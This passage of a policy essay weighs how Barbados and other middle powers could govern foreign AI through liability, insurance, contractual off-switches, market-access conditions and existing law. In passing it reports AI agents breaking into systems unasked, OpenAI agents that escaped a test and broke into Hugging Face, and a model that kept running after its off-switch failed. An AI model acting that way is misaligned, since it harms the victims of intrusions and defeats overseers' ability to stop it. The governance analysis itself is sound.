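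Several parties may also share the blame. Plaintiffs could sue the company that made the agent, the one that deployed it or the one that failed to keep it out, according to *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026), a Reuters report. The Barbadian bank's customers might therefore sue the bank itself. At the conference Reuters covered, AI executives avoided saying whether their companies should pay. Google's infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, compared the issue to whether computer makers should be liable when someone uses their devices to cause harm. That comparison fits a hacker who misuses a chatbot better than an agent that breaks in without anyone asking it to.

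These obstacles weaken developers' incentive to be careful. Suppose each break-in costs the victim $10 million, but only one victim in five can prove who was responsible and collect. The developer then expects to pay $2 million per break-in, so it has no financial reason to spend $3 million on preventing one. If it had to share its records after an incident, and half of all victims could then prove their case, it would expect to pay $5 million and would have a reason to spend the $3 million.

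Barbados could improve its position by asking AI developers for insurance before it buys from them. In oil shipping, an international convention makes a tanker's owner liable for a spill, up to a limit, without proof of carelessness. Tankers carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil need insurance to enter a member country's port, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Barbados could likewise require a developer that wants a government contract to show that an insurer would pay Barbadian victims.

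Such a condition would not bind a developer that sells nothing in Barbados, though its agents could still reach the bank. Insurance would also be too small to cover a catastrophe, and once damages exceed everything a company owns, it has little more to lose from a larger disaster. Liability therefore works best for ordinary break-ins and failures, and can't replace tests and limits for the worst risks.

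### An off-switch for the buyer

Mottley also wanted governments to be able to stop using what they buy. She said she must be able, as a condition of purchase, to tell a supplier that its product is finished in her country.

Stopping an AI system that runs over the internet is technically simple. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that the easiest way is to disconnect the user from the data centre. Stopping software on a local device from elsewhere is harder, because it requires remote access and a switch that the user has not disabled. But a ministry that runs a model on its own computers can turn them off.

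Managing without the system is the harder part for a ministry. If hospital staff have forgotten how to schedule operations by hand, the minister will hesitate to use the switch even when the software is making dangerous mistakes. A purchase contract should therefore also give the hospital its data in a usable form and require regular practice with both the backup and the switch. According to Fladgate, an automated off-switch failed on 20 September 2026, and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

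An off-switch of this kind protects Barbados only from systems it has bought. If a foreign agent attacks a Barbadian bank, only the developer or whoever runs the agent's computers can shut the agent down. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has suggested that the law might require companies to have such a switch and that an outside body might check that it works. A bill in the US Congress, the Kill Switch Act, would let certain agencies demand that a company disable or restrict a tool, according to HuffPost Greece's *«Kill switch» για την ΑΙ*. Barbados would need a way to ask one of those agencies for help during an attack.

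Importing countries also have reason to be wary of foreign laws that make AI systems easier to shut down, because such laws could make it easier to cut off foreign users, as the US government did in June. The buyer's contract should distinguish an emergency shutdown of a dangerous system from a withdrawal of service for political reasons.

### Access to the market as leverage

A purchase contract covers one customer, but countries could instead set conditions for entering their whole market. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, which suggests that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members admit only developers that accept mandatory testing before release and independent audits. Macron similarly suggested that developers accept the Paris Call's principles in return for market access, but those principles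 are vaguer, so a regulator would find it harder to decide whether a developer had broken them.

Together, those five countries and the whole EU would form a large market of roughly 2.3 billion people. Their combined GDP was about $32 trillion in 2024, slightly more than that of the United States and about 29% of the world total.

Whether that is enough depends on what they demand. Suppose a developer makes $10 billion a year in profit, spread across countries in proportion to GDP. It will accept a condition only if leaving the market would cost it more than complying. The table compares three invented conditions: tests and audits that cost $50 million a year, a worldwide release delay that costs $800 million a year, and giving up a model worth $5 billion a year.

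| Market | Yearly profit at stake | Accept the tests? | Accept the delay? | Give up the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed coalition | $2.9 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
| The EU alone | $1.7 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil alone | $200 million | Yes | No | No |
| The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) | $10 million | No | No | No |

On these figures, a coalition could get a developer to accept tests and even a delay, but could not stop it from building its most valuable system. The coalition's real leverage may be smaller, because AI spending is probably more concentrated in the United States than GDP is, or larger, if investors value the developer for its future growth abroad.

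#### What developers can withhold

A developer can respond by withholding a product, as Anthropic did in every market when it declined to sell Mythos Preview. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its new models that handle both images and text from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Europeans lost little because they could use other companies' models, but a country that needed the newest model to defend its networks would lose more.

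A country's threat to exclude a developer is therefore believable only if its hospitals and banks can switch to another supplier. Brookings recommends that middle powers work together on modest aims, including being able to choose between systems and switch from one to another. Being able to switch would give them more bargaining power in any dispute, whether over safety or price.

Rules about sales also don't cover models that nobody sells. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped from a test, and a ban on selling them in Brazil would have made no difference. A coalition could go further and refuse all products from any developer that trains or uses untested frontier models internally. The developer would risk its whole income in those countries, but the demand would also be closer to the last column of the table, where the coalition no longer has leverage.

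The developer's government may object even if the developer does not. In autumn 2026 President Trump asked American companies to stop sharing unreleased models with AISI, and Anthropic withheld its new Claude Mythos 5.1 from British testers. He has since reportedly reversed the request, according to ITPro's *Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules*. While the request stood, Anthropic could not have complied with both it and a rule requiring a foreign institute such as AISI to test models before release. The United States can also retaliate through trade. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies, a day before the first payments were due, because Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

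Buyers have some power over Washington too. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported that Macron argued at the June summit that sharing Mythos more widely was in America's interest, since nobody would buy American AI that might stop working at any moment. The aircraft industry offers an encouraging precedent. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes within five months, China, Indonesia and the EU grounded the plane in March 2019 while the American regulator still considered it safe, and the regulator followed within days. However, evidence about an AI system may be much less clear than two crashes of the same model.

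#### Europe's record

European regulators have sometimes made AI companies change their products quickly. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after explaining more clearly how it used people's data and giving them more ways to object. These changes cost OpenAI little, so the case doesn't show that a developer would accept an expensive delay.

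The AI Act gives the EU more power. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use that power. Experience with privacy law suggests that large fines are possible but slow. The Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, almost three years after opening its inquiry.

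#### Small markets

Barbados can't repeat what Italy did, because losing sales there would barely affect a developer. Jamaica's technology minister, Andrew Wheatley, wants the Caribbean to act together and says one CARICOM position counts for much more than 15 separate ones. Jamaica Information Service's *Caribbean Countries Encouraged to Pursue Coordinated Approach to Governance of AI* (2026) reports that a regional task force has recommended common policies.

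Negotiating jointly would help Caribbean countries, but the table suggests that even CARICOM's market is too small for a developer to recover the cost of a special test. Its members would do better to admit models that have passed the tests of the EU or a larger coalition. The developer would already have paid for those tests, so requiring them would give it no reason to leave. The members could add a few demands that cost little to meet, such as an off-switch clause with the same wording in all 15 countries.

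A large coalition might also fall apart. If India admitted an untested model while the others waited, Indian companies would get it first, and the other members would face pressure to follow. Governments may also prefer to use their influence for something else. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that safety advocates should turn from global governance to the national interests of middle powers. On that view, liability and off-switches are easier to justify to a parliament than worldwide testing because they protect the voters who pay for them.

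### Enforcing existing law

The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch thinks governments are looking for new powers when they have not used the ones they have. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, criticised the September appeal because a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, during which companies would carry on as before. He said the real danger was losing control of the companies, not of the technology. The EU and the United States could already enforce European law and laws against computer attacks, and hold developers liable, cash.ch reported. He expected the threat of prison for executives, or fines in the billions, to end reckless behaviour quickly.

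He is probably right that applying existing law is faster than negotiating new international rules. Italy got ChatGPT changed within weeks, whereas the rules for sharing virus samples and vaccines are still unfinished after years of talks. A European regulator can also apply existing law to a company that sells in Europe without agreement from Washington or Beijing.

But executives may be harder to imprison than he suggests. Laws against hacking usually require intent, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that an executive intended a break-in that surprised the company's own engineers. The case would be stronger if the company had ignored earlier break-ins by the same system.

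Civil law looks more promising. From 9 December 2026, EU countries are due to apply new product liability rules that cover software, including AI. People injured by a defective system will be able to claim compensation without proving that the developer was careless. But only individuals can claim, so a bank would have to use another law to recover its losses.

Poorer countries can also use this approach, as the Philippines did when it blocked Grok under a 2012 cybercrime law. It works less well for them against a developer with no local office, staff or sales. No country's existing law reaches a dangerous project in a place that chooses to tolerate it. Governments would need an agreement to deal with such projects, but they could enforce their own laws while they negotiated it.
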